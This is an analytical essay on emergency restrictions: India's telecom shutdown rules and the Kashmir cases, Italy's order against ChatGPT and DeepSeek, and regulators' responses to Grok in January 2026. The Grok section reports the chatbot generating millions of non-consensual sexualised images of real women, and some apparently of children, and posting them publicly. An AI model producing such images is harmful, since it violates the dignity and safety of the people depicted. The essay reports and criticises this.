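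Nearly everyone affected by a shutdown is innocent. In March 2026, officials in Jammu and Kashmir restricted mobile data, calls and texts during protests over the killing of Iran's supreme leader. SFLC.in's *Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), a page that also collects the group's posts about India, describes students applying to medical college who couldn't receive the one-time passwords the application form required.

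### The rules of 2017 and 2024

Indian law allows a government to suspend telecom services only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The suspension must also be necessary or expedient for a listed purpose, such as public order or the security of the state, as PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* explains. The procedure comes from the Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* and, since November 2024, its *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024*.

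Both versions follow the same steps. The home secretary of the central or state government signs a suspension order with written reasons. If circumstances make that impossible, an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank can sign instead, but the home secretary must confirm the order within 24 hours or it lapses. A police officer of at least superintendent rank then passes the order to a designated officer at each telecom company, who carries it out. A review committee of three senior civil servants receives a copy, meets within days, and records whether the order complies with the governing Act.

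| | 2017 Rules | 2024 Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | No duty | Duty to publish, with no deadline or place |
| Area and type of service | No requirement | The order must define both |
| Alternatives | No requirement | The official must first consider whether other reasonable means would work |
| Longest single order | No limit until an amendment of 2020 set fifteen days | Fifteen days |
| Number of renewals | No limit | No limit |
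| Committee must meet within | Five working days | Five days |
| Committee's power | Records findings | Records findings and may set the order aside |

The chief secretary, a state's most senior civil servant, chairs its review committee. The other members are the law secretary and one more secretary. The home secretary, who signs the orders, can't be a member, but the reviewers all work in the same government. SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* objects that the committee has no judge and keeps its deliberations private. The secrecy is the more serious problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a committee considered an order carefully, approved it without scrutiny or never met. The lack of a judge is less serious than it looks, since a chief secretary outranks a home secretary and can easily overrule one.

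### Kashmir

On 4 August 2019 the Indian government cut off the internet, mobile calls and landlines in Kashmir. The next day it revoked the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, the country's only Muslim-majority state, and divided it into two territories under central control (Newslaundry, *Kashmir lockdown*, 2020).

Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the orders in the Supreme Court of India but could not show them to the judges. The government first claimed that it could withhold them. It later dropped the claim and produced samples, explaining that officials were withdrawing and changing the orders from day to day. In *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India* (2020), Justice Ramana dealt with the missing orders before any question of rights. He held that the state must publish such orders because people need to read an order to challenge it.

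The ruling, on 10 January 2020, also held that the constitution protects speech and professional activity over the internet, so restrictions on them must pass a proportionality test. Governments may not suspend the internet indefinitely. The 2017 Rules required the review committee to meet only once, but Ramana required it to conduct further reviews, each within seven working days of the previous one. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020), the court still allowed governments to cut off a region completely if the shutdown is temporary, necessary and proportionate.

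The ruling did not itself reconnect Kashmir. According to Firstpost's *Supreme Court tells Jammu and Kashmir govt to review internet ban*, the judges told the local government to review its orders within a week and to restore connections for essential services. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020) noted that they did not order an immediate end to the ban, and The Leaflet reported that they stopped short of calling the shutdown illegal. The headline of Global Voices' *Supreme Court of India declares internet ban in Jammu and Kashmir unconstitutional* (2020) is therefore too strong. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, complain that the court endorsed the right principles but gave no immediate relief to 12.5 million people, who were living through the longest shutdown any democracy had imposed.

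The court rejected the government's argument for secrecy but left the shutdown in place. The judges had some reason to be cautious, because the government cited a danger to life and a court that has seen only a sample of the orders can't easily decide which to strike down. But the government had caused that difficulty by withholding the other orders. The judges could have followed the Strasbourg court's approach to Georgia's missing camera footage and treated any order the state would not produce as one it could not justify.

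### The return of 4G

Later that month officials restored 2G service for a list of approved websites, and in March 2020 they dropped the list. Faster mobile service stayed off. When the pandemic closed schools and clinics, journalists, private schools and others asked the Supreme Court to restore 4G. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Foundation For Media ... vs Union Territory Of Jammu And* (2020), the petitioners said that the local government had not even set up a review committee. They also argued that it could confine the restriction to troubled areas, and that terrorist incidents had fallen since the internet reached the region. (That last argument is weak, since a great deal else had changed in Kashmir over those years.)

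On 11 May the same three judges disposed of the case by sending the question to a special committee, which was to determine "immediately" whether the restrictions were still necessary. Supreme Court Observer lists the committee's members as the central government's home secretary, its communications secretary and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir. As Sen (2020) points out in *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court's refusal to lift internet restrictions*, the judges did not rule on whether the 2G order was constitutional or give the petitioners a remedy.

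The petitioner had complained that the authorities were not reviewing their own orders, and the court left the review to the authorities. It put the central home secretary on the review committee, although his ministry oversaw the territory and had a stake in the outcome. This was a step backwards from the 2017 Rules, which keep home secretaries off review committees because home departments issue the orders.

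Officials restored 4G on a trial basis in two districts in August 2020 and throughout Jammu and Kashmir on 5 February 2021, eighteen months after it was cut off. No court had ordered them to restore it. The record of proceedings in the Supreme Court of India's *Foundation for Media Professionals versus Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2024) shows that an application in the 4G case was still before the judges three years later. The fifteen-day cap on each order, introduced in 2020, would not have prevented an eighteen-month restriction, because a home secretary can issue thirty-seven orders in a row.

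### Rumours, mobs and the evidence on violence

The government's best case for shutdowns is that they can slow rumours that lead to mob killings, which has little to do with Kashmir's constitutional status. In July 2018, villagers in the Dhule district of Maharashtra beat five men to death after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Other mobs killed people that year over similar messages. A local official who sees such a rumour spreading has perhaps an hour to act, cannot read encrypted messages, and cannot quickly reach everyone who has received one. Cutting off mobile data is one of the few things the official can do immediately. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, made a related argument about Kashmir in 2019, when he asked how he could cut militants off from their handlers while leaving everyone else connected.

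In the decision rule, h may be several lives and c a night without data for one district. That can justify a short, local shutdown even when the official is unsure that violence is coming. The justification is weaker by the fifth day, when the crowd has gone home and the shops still can't take card payments.

It is harder to establish whether r is large, or even positive. In the posts mentioned above, SFLC.in argues that rumours also travel by phone call and word of mouth, and that people without the internet can't check whether a story is false. It criticises Assam for leaving voice calls and broadband on while cutting mobile data, since inflammatory messages could still get through. A state that leaves calls on stops fewer rumours, but it lets people ring for an ambulance, and a government looking for the least restrictive measure ought to leave them on.

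Jan Rydzak, a political scientist, tested how internet shutdowns affected protest in India in 2016 in a working paper, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019). (A bandh is a general strike.) He compared how protests developed from day to day with and without a shutdown. Violence grew more from one day to the next under a blackout than where the internet stayed on, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. His explanation is that a peaceful march takes much more coordination than a riot. Organisers who can't agree on a route or call people off lose control of the crowd, and those who turn up anyway use tactics that need no planning.

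The design can't rule out that officials cut the internet where they already expect trouble. A police chief with informants knows things that no dataset contains, so some of the extra violence would have happened anyway. Counts of protests also depend heavily on news reports, which are harder to file during a shutdown, so they would tend to understate violence during blackouts. The study covers one year of protests, whereas the Dhule killings were a lynching that took a single afternoon. It is good evidence against the claim that shutdowns reliably calm unrest, but it does not settle whether a three-hour cut can stop a lynching.

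In a cruder example, Nepal's government blocked at least 26 social media platforms in 2025, and more than 75 people died in the mass protests that followed, according to Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026). The government reversed the block within days. The protesters also objected to corruption, so the block was not solely to blame, but it clearly did not keep the peace.

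The Indian government could settle much of this, because states know when and where each shutdown was in force and their police keep records of violence. In December 2024, a member of parliament asked whether the government had considered an independent inquiry into the effects of shutdowns. The minister's written answer, in the Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to Telecommunication, Act 2023* (2024), was no. He said that the internet's contribution to citizens' well-being had to be balanced against its misuse by anti-social elements, on the assessment of local authorities. That may be the right balance, but the government is asking for a good deal of trust when it claims that shutdowns save lives and declines to check.

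### How many shutdowns

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, count at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. India had 65, across 12 states and territories. This was its lowest total since 2017 but the second highest in the world, after Myanmar's 95. Rosson and Anthonio wrote for Access Now, a digital rights organisation that coordinates a campaign against shutdowns and regards every one as unacceptable.

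Access Now combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, and adds earlier cases when it learns of them. Its definition is wider than SFLC.in's because it counts slowed connections and blocked messaging apps as well as complete cuts. It also tries to count decisions to restrict access rather than individual interruptions. For example, during Iraq's exam periods in 2025, officials cut the internet 36 times nationwide and another 16 times in Iraqi Kurdistan, which Access Now recorded as six shutdowns. Its method has changed over the years, so comparisons across many years are less reliable.

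A more basic problem is that the total counts an afternoon's shutdown in one Indian district the same as a year-long shutdown of a whole territory. India's lower figure is probably good news, but it could hide longer or wider shutdowns. It also doesn't show that the rules are working, because the number of shutdowns depends partly on how much unrest there was. A better measure would multiply the number of people affected by the hours they spent offline, but calculating it would require the shutdown orders.

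### Orders that nobody can read

A parliamentary committee under Shashi Tharoor looked for such records and reported on 1 December 2021, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and its Impact*. It was unhappy that neither the telecom department nor the home ministry had any information on the procedures states followed under the 2017 Rules. It asked for a public record of every suspension, with the reasons, the duration and the review committee's decision, according to Parfore's *Need mechanism to decide on merit, appropriateness of telecom services, internet shutdowns*. In its December 2024 answer to parliament, the government left publication to the states and rejected quarterly compliance reports.

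States have also shut down the internet when there was no emergency. Rajasthan cut mobile internet in many areas in September 2021 to stop cheating in an exam for teachers, and Assam cut it statewide in September 2024 during a test for government jobs. It is hard to describe cheating as a threat to public safety, and invigilators can collect phones at the door instead. Rosson and Anthonio found eleven exam shutdowns in six countries in 2025, none of them in India. The practice may have stopped in India, or that year's cases may have gone unrecorded.

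The ruling and the new rules have improved some orders. SFLC.in found that orders in Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 named particular cell towers or a radius in kilometres, and distinguished 2G from faster data. But the orders still gave the same vague references to "anti-national elements" as reasons, and people often saw an order only after it had expired. In Manipur, where ethnic violence broke out in May 2023, officials renewed the shutdown every five days with the same text. Orders there began to include some limited restoration of access after the state's High Court stepped in that June, so outside review can have an effect.

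In December 2025, Assam's home department ordered an internet shutdown in two districts, citing the 2017 Rules, which the 2024 Rules had replaced more than a year earlier. The 2017 Rules contain no duty to publish. The order also gave no end date, which was unlawful under either set of rules because of the Bhasin ruling.

That month's events in Malkangiri, a district of Odisha, show how the review rule can fail even if the committee is conscientious. On 7 December, after a tribal woman's body was found, a crowd attacked a village. The next evening the state suspended internet services for 24 hours. It then extended the suspension six times, until noon on 15 December, although reports described the situation as stabilising. SFLC.in found none of the seven orders on the state's website, though newspapers had printed the text of one.

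No order lasted longer than 36 hours, and the committee had five days to review each, so every order could expire before its review was due, leaving the committee nothing to set aside. When the first review fell due on 13 December, the sixth order was in force. The committee could have met sooner or treated the seven orders as one long shutdown, but the rules did not require it to. Short orders are supposed to force officials to reconsider, but here they could also lapse before the committee had to review them. Manipur's five-day renewals had much the same effect under a deadline of five working days.

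A judge could have examined the whole series of orders, but only if someone had brought a case, which is easier to do with copies of the orders. The internal committee receives the orders even when they are not published, so it can still review them. Secrecy mostly hinders people outside the government who have a reason to insist on a review, such as a shopkeeper who has lost a week's trade or a reporter who would notice that the fourth order has the same wording as the first.

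Advance warning of a shutdown might set off a last rush of messages, but that is no reason to withhold the order once the phones have stopped working. Under the 2024 Rules, a junior official's order already lapses after 24 hours if the home secretary doesn't confirm it. The Rules could make an unpublished order lapse after 24 hours too, and telecom companies could then restore service without waiting for a court. A notice on a website wouldn't be enough, because the people under the order can't open it, but radio and newspapers would reach them.

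## Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Pasquale Stanzione, the president of Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, and restored it four weeks later. The authority took until November 2024 to reach a final decision, which included a fine of 15 million euros. In 2026 a court in Rome annulled that decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

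The authority published its order and reasons immediately, which Indian states rarely do with their own orders. OpenAI therefore knew what it had to answer, and outsiders can check whether the reasons were urgent.

### The order of 30 March

The authority, the Garante, normally acts through a board of four members. In an urgent case the president may act alone, but the measure lapses unless the board confirms it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) explained. The board ratified this order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The review was quick but not very independent, since the president sits on the board. OpenAI could have gone to court, but it chose to cooperate.

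AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported the authority's announcement on 31 March, which mentioned a data breach eleven days earlier that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The legal complaints went beyond the breach. According to L'Indipendente's *Il Garante della privacy dispone il blocco immediato di ChatGPT in Italia* (2023), the authority found that OpenAI had not told people how it collected and kept their data, and had no legal basis for collecting and keeping it. (Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data.) Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the later fining decision, lists two more grounds: ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI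 intended the service for people over 13.

The text of the order limited data processing and did not block the service, as the jurist Vitalba Azzollini pointed out in reply to commentators who had called it a block (Azzollini (2023), *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*). Il Foglio thought that in practice it meant ChatGPT could no longer be accessible from Italy. Il Foglio was right about the effect, because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user has typed. The order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company twenty days to reply. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and told the authority that it was willing to cooperate.

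### Articles 58 and 66

Stanzione used Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets every national data protection authority warn or reprimand a company, order it to comply with the law by a set date, or limit or ban its data processing, temporarily or permanently. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 58 sets no maximum length for a temporary limitation. Under the GDPR's preamble, measures should be necessary and proportionate, and an authority should hear a party before taking a measure that would harm it.

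Article 66 covers urgent measures when a company operates across several EU countries. Normally such a company is handled by one lead authority, that of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. Under Article 66, another country's authority may step in if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Its measures apply only in its own country and may last no more than three months. It must explain them without delay to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the board for an opinion or a binding decision.

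The Garante did not need Article 66 in March 2023. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority and each country could act alone. The three-month limit therefore did not apply. A company with an office in Dublin gets a firm end date for an emergency measure, while a company without one has to rely on the authority's restraint. (The EU's AI Act contains provisional powers of its own.)

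### Twenty-nine days

On 11 April, after OpenAI had supplied information, the board conditionally suspended the limitation. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of the conditions, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). It had to publish a privacy policy (Chiara, 2025). It also had to stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on personal data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. It had to give people who had never used ChatGPT a way to object to the use of their data, and require new users to state their age. The deadline was 15 May for an information campaign in the Italian mass media and 30 September for a proper age-verification system.

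ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and given people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also asked new users for their date of birth and turned away anyone whose answer put them under 13.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that these were concrete changes to a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that OpenAI made them because a regulator forced it to. The timing supports this, since ChatGPT had been running for four months without them. The same commentary credits the European investigations of 2023 with helping to push OpenAI to set up in Europe. That is more doubtful, because OpenAI had founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the Italian order.

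### What the block cost programmers

The innocent parties here were Italians who used ChatGPT for work or study. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, tried to measure the harm to the programmers among them. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every action on a public project.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the order. This first version of the study covered about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days to cancel out anything affecting all three. The study measured output by releases, which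 are finished versions of software that others can download. Only 2.4% of users published a release on a given day, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third business day.

The economists have since replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, apart from a fall in how often users closed issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Over the first two business days they were about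 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code they struggled to correct, though they acknowledge that it may just have been a distraction.

The beginners' result has limits too. The study counts anyone who opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include a veteran who joined GitHub late. When the economists corrected for testing many outcomes, the improvement in accepted changes held up well, but the increase in output was only weakly significant on one measure and not significant on two others. The four days came just before Easter, and the data cover only public projects. Programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, so the study measures the effect of losing one chatbot, not all AI assistance.

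Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week, on Google's relative scale. Use of Tor bridges, a less visible way into an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of the network barely changed. People who searched may not have got through, and the study had no daily data on VPN use. Still, some of the programmers counted as blocked were probably using ChatGPT all week, which would make the block's effects look smaller than they were.

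*Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ban. Mirova Research Center's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a paper by Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that shares of the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than comparable European shares during the ban. Losing one chatbot for a month seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, so investors may have been expecting further restrictions.

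In the decision rule, c was therefore probably small for programmers and may even have been negative for beginners. Nobody knew this on 30 March, so an authority can't claim credit for it. The studies also don't cover people who used ChatGPT for something other than code.

### Whether it was urgent

On 2 April 2023 a contributor to an Italian mailing list complained that the order gave no reasons for its urgency. In reply, Antonio (2023) guessed that the reason was the data breach, not the personal data in the training set.

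The breach was a poor reason for haste. OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline on 20 March and fixed the fault, so the leak had ended ten days before the order. OpenAI may have deserved a penalty for failing to report the breach to the authority, but a penalty could wait for a hearing. The complaint about training was no more urgent. OpenAI had already trained the model, and cutting off Italian users did not remove Italians' data from it. The block stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from people it had not properly informed, but a privacy notice would have solved much of that problem, and an authority can order a company to publish one within a week.

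The risk to children is the best argument for acting at once, because a child could come across something harmful at any time. However, the authority let ChatGPT return in April with a question about date of birth, which a child can answer falsely. It gave OpenAI until the end of September to build a better age check, so it evidently thought the remaining risk was tolerable for five months.

Advance notice would not have made the measure ineffective either. The best remaining justification is that the restriction was brief and easy to undo. This is fairly accurate, but the restriction had no set end date, and it was brief mostly because OpenAI cooperated.

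Stanzione could have first ordered OpenAI to comply by a set date, roughly as the board did twelve days later. Defenders of the emergency order can answer that OpenAI might have ignored a deadline from one national regulator in a country where it had no office. This argument has some force, though no one can test it. But the speed of OpenAI's changes does not show that the danger was urgent, because losing a country's users puts pressure on a company either way.

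In August 2024 the Irish authority took a less drastic course with X, the social media company. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The authority went to a judge at the start and targeted the training rather than people's access to the chatbot.

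On balance, the Italian order led to real changes, but its published grounds did not justify skipping a hearing. Still, the authority's later conduct suggests that it acted in good faith. After OpenAI responded, the board quickly replaced the ban with a list of required fixes, and it let the service return once OpenAI had made the most urgent ones. An official using privacy as a pretext to keep ChatGPT out would have had little reason to do that.

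### The fine and the appeal

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. The authority sent OpenAI another request for information in October 2023 and notified it of the alleged violations in January 2024. OpenAI answered in writing and at a hearing that April. The dates below come mainly from the judgment that ended the case.

| Date | Step | Days since the emergency order |
|---|---|---|
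| 30 March 2023 | President signs the emergency order | 0 |
| 8 April 2023 | Board ratifies it | 9 |
| 11 April 2023 | Board suspends it on conditions | 12 |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns | 29 |
| 26 January 2024 | Authority notifies OpenAI of alleged violations | 302 |
| 15 February 2024 | Irish authority recognises OpenAI's Irish establishment | 322 |
| 2 November 2024 | Authority adopts the fine | 583 |
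| 20 December 2024 | Authority announces the fine | 631 |
| 21 March 2025 | Rome court suspends the fine | 722 |
| 18 March 2026 | Rome court annulls the decision | 1,084 |

The authority found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had not identified a legal basis for training, had informed users poorly and had not set up age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign required in April 2023. The authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month campaign across Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the fine excessive and far above its Italian revenue at the time. Cross-Border Data Forum also questioned the amount, which was close to Clearview AI's 20 million euro fine for mass biometric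 surveillance, but thought the underlying findings were hard to contest.

Before ruling, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. Its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) addressed only one of OpenAI's ten objections, that the wrong authority had decided the case. Judge Damiana Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January 2024. But twenty days later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. Colla followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment in the EU before the final decision. Under that rule, the Garante should have sent the whole file to Ireland in February 2024.

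The Garante had sent Ireland the file on continuing violations but kept those it regarded as finished before February 2024, arguing that no lead authority existed when OpenAI committed them. Colla found no legal basis for this division. The opinion refers "mainly" to continuing violations, so it does not exclude finished ones. She also objected that a court would have to examine the violations before it could say which authority was entitled to examine them. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI cases to Ireland.

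The commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* (June 2026) disputes this reasoning. It accepts that Ireland became the lead authority in 2024 but doubts that this gave Ireland any power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If it didn't, no authority can now punish what happened at ChatGPT's launch. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by contrast, presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. Colla's rule has the advantage that anyone can tell from a date which authority is in charge. But the commentary identifies a real gap, and the judgment does not explain how Ireland could fill it.

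The Garante lost the case because it was too slow. It took nineteen months after the emergency order to reach a decision, which was later overturned. If it had finished within ten months, the Irish recognition would have come too late to affect the case.

The annulment covers only the November 2024 decision, not the emergency order, and it leaves open whether OpenAI broke the GDPR. In March 2026 the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. In June ADVANT Nctm described the Italian chapter as closed "for now". When the court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

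### DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek, which people had downloaded millions of times within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The order limited their processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect. This time the Garante had asked for information first, two days earlier, and the companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

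The Garante had a better reason to act against DeepSeek than against OpenAI. It had first tried a milder step, and the answer from the companies behind DeepSeek suggested that a deadline for compliance would achieve nothing. It had also given them a brief chance to respond. But the order has not led DeepSeek to make changes like OpenAI's. In March 2026, more than thirteen months after the order, Cross-Border Data Forum reported that the ban was still in place and that DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market.

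The threat of losing the Italian market worked on OpenAI, which wanted to stay in Italy and was already setting up in Dublin. When a company is willing to leave, the same power only keeps the service out, and much of the harm falls on the people who wanted to use it. Keeping it out may be right if the companies won't say what they do with Italians' data. But the restriction is no longer brief, and the authority should by now defend it with a final decision.

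After the Rome ruling, a company might escape a final decision by opening an establishment in the EU. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no establishment there. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that if DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before a fine, the court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other pending one. Meanwhile, nothing in Article 58 requires the Garante to review its order against DeepSeek. Had the limitation been imposed under Article 66, it would have expired by 30 April 2025.

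## The blocking of Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, plainly created an emergency, whereas Italy's data protection authority had struggled to show that ChatGPT did. In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owns, began using Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, undressed or in sexual poses.

Anyone could tag Grok's public account on X under a stranger's photo, and it would publicly post the altered picture there. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that tagged the account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and almost all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Only 6% of a sample of 20,000 Grok images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users.

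### How many images, and how fast

The rate at which Grok produced sexualised images matters more than the total, because it determines how many more appear during a delay. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to show that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that looked for women and another that looked for sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, a rate of about 140 a minute.

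The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a British non-profit that Musk once sued unsuccessfully over its research on X; his appeal was pending that January. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about three million, or 190 a minute. It also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total, or one every 41 seconds. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and an AI tool can also misjudge someone's age.

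The third estimate comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported that she followed the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. According to TechSpot, she put the sexualised share of Grok's output at 85%, well above the other two estimates. Her data cover a single day early in the craze and may not represent the rest of it.

The three estimates agree fairly well on the rate, but none of them measures the number of images of real people made without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people. The CCDH also counted images of anyone in swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. The number of unlawful images must therefore be lower than three million, by an unknown amount.

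The case for acting quickly is strong even if we discount the estimates heavily. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. Four days is very little time for a company to make its case, but at the estimated rates Grok would post between 650,000 and 1.1 million more sexualised images in that time. If only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it, that would be at least 65,000 images. Deleting them later is a poor remedy, because people have already seen and copied them. X also hadn't deleted all the worst images, since 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January.

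Regulators could also see that the danger was real, since the images were in public view. This means that p in the decision rule was close to 1.

### Who restricted what

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | X | Only paying users could make images through the Grok account | X added a limit on content on 14 January |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Access to Grok | Restored on 1 February, on conditions, after X promised safeguards |
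| 11 January | Malaysia | Access to Grok | Restored on 23 January, after X reported new safeguards |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Nothing; it opened an investigation | Still undecided in October |
| 14 January | X | The Grok account could no longer put real people in revealing clothing | X set no end date |
| 14 January | California | Nothing at first; the attorney general opened an investigation, and a cease-and-desist letter followed | The letter had no force without a court |
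| 26 January | European Commission | Nothing; it opened formal proceedings | Still open in December |

(The timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the non-profit behind Bouchaud's study, puts both national blocks on 12 January.)

X's first limit was badly targeted. It stopped free users from making even harmless edits, while paying users could still use Grok to undress real people. AI Forensics found that verified users, roughly the paying ones, had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on as before, they would still have produced about 44,000 sexualised images of women a day, based on the *New York Times* figures. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but only by shutting out most users, including those who had done nothing wrong.

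The limit of 14 January targeted the harm itself. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said it would block the generation of such images where they were illegal. Gizmodo noted that the rules differed between tagging the Grok account and using the separate Grok tab on X.

The Indonesian and Malaysian governments went further and blocked Grok altogether, though not X. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had first written to X and xAI, and that their replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The objection was reasonable, because a woman can report a picture only after someone has posted it, and by then her colleagues may have seen it. The regulator said the block would last until there were effective safeguards, so the companies knew what they had to do to end it. It had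 also given them a chance to answer before the block took effect, which OpenAI did not get in Italy.

### Article 70

The European Commission has an emergency power for cases like this under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. Under Article 70, the Commission may order interim measures against such a platform if the matter is urgent because users risk serious damage. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. Unlike the Italian order against ChatGPT, which had no end date, the Commission's order must run for a specified period, though the Commission may renew it as far as is necessary and appropriate.

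The Commission can use this power only within proceedings that could lead to a formal finding that the platform broke the Act, and in early January it had not opened any over Grok. On 8 January it ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok until the end of 2026, which protected evidence but did not help the women in the pictures. The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* stressed that the order was not a new investigation.

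The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they cover whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding it. The Commission also said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service" (reproduced in Advanced Television, 2026).

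The Commission seems never to have issued an interim order. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, discusses the investigation more than ten months later and doesn't mention one. On the day the case opened, though, a Commission spokesman said that limiting the images was not enough and that they had to disappear completely, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026).

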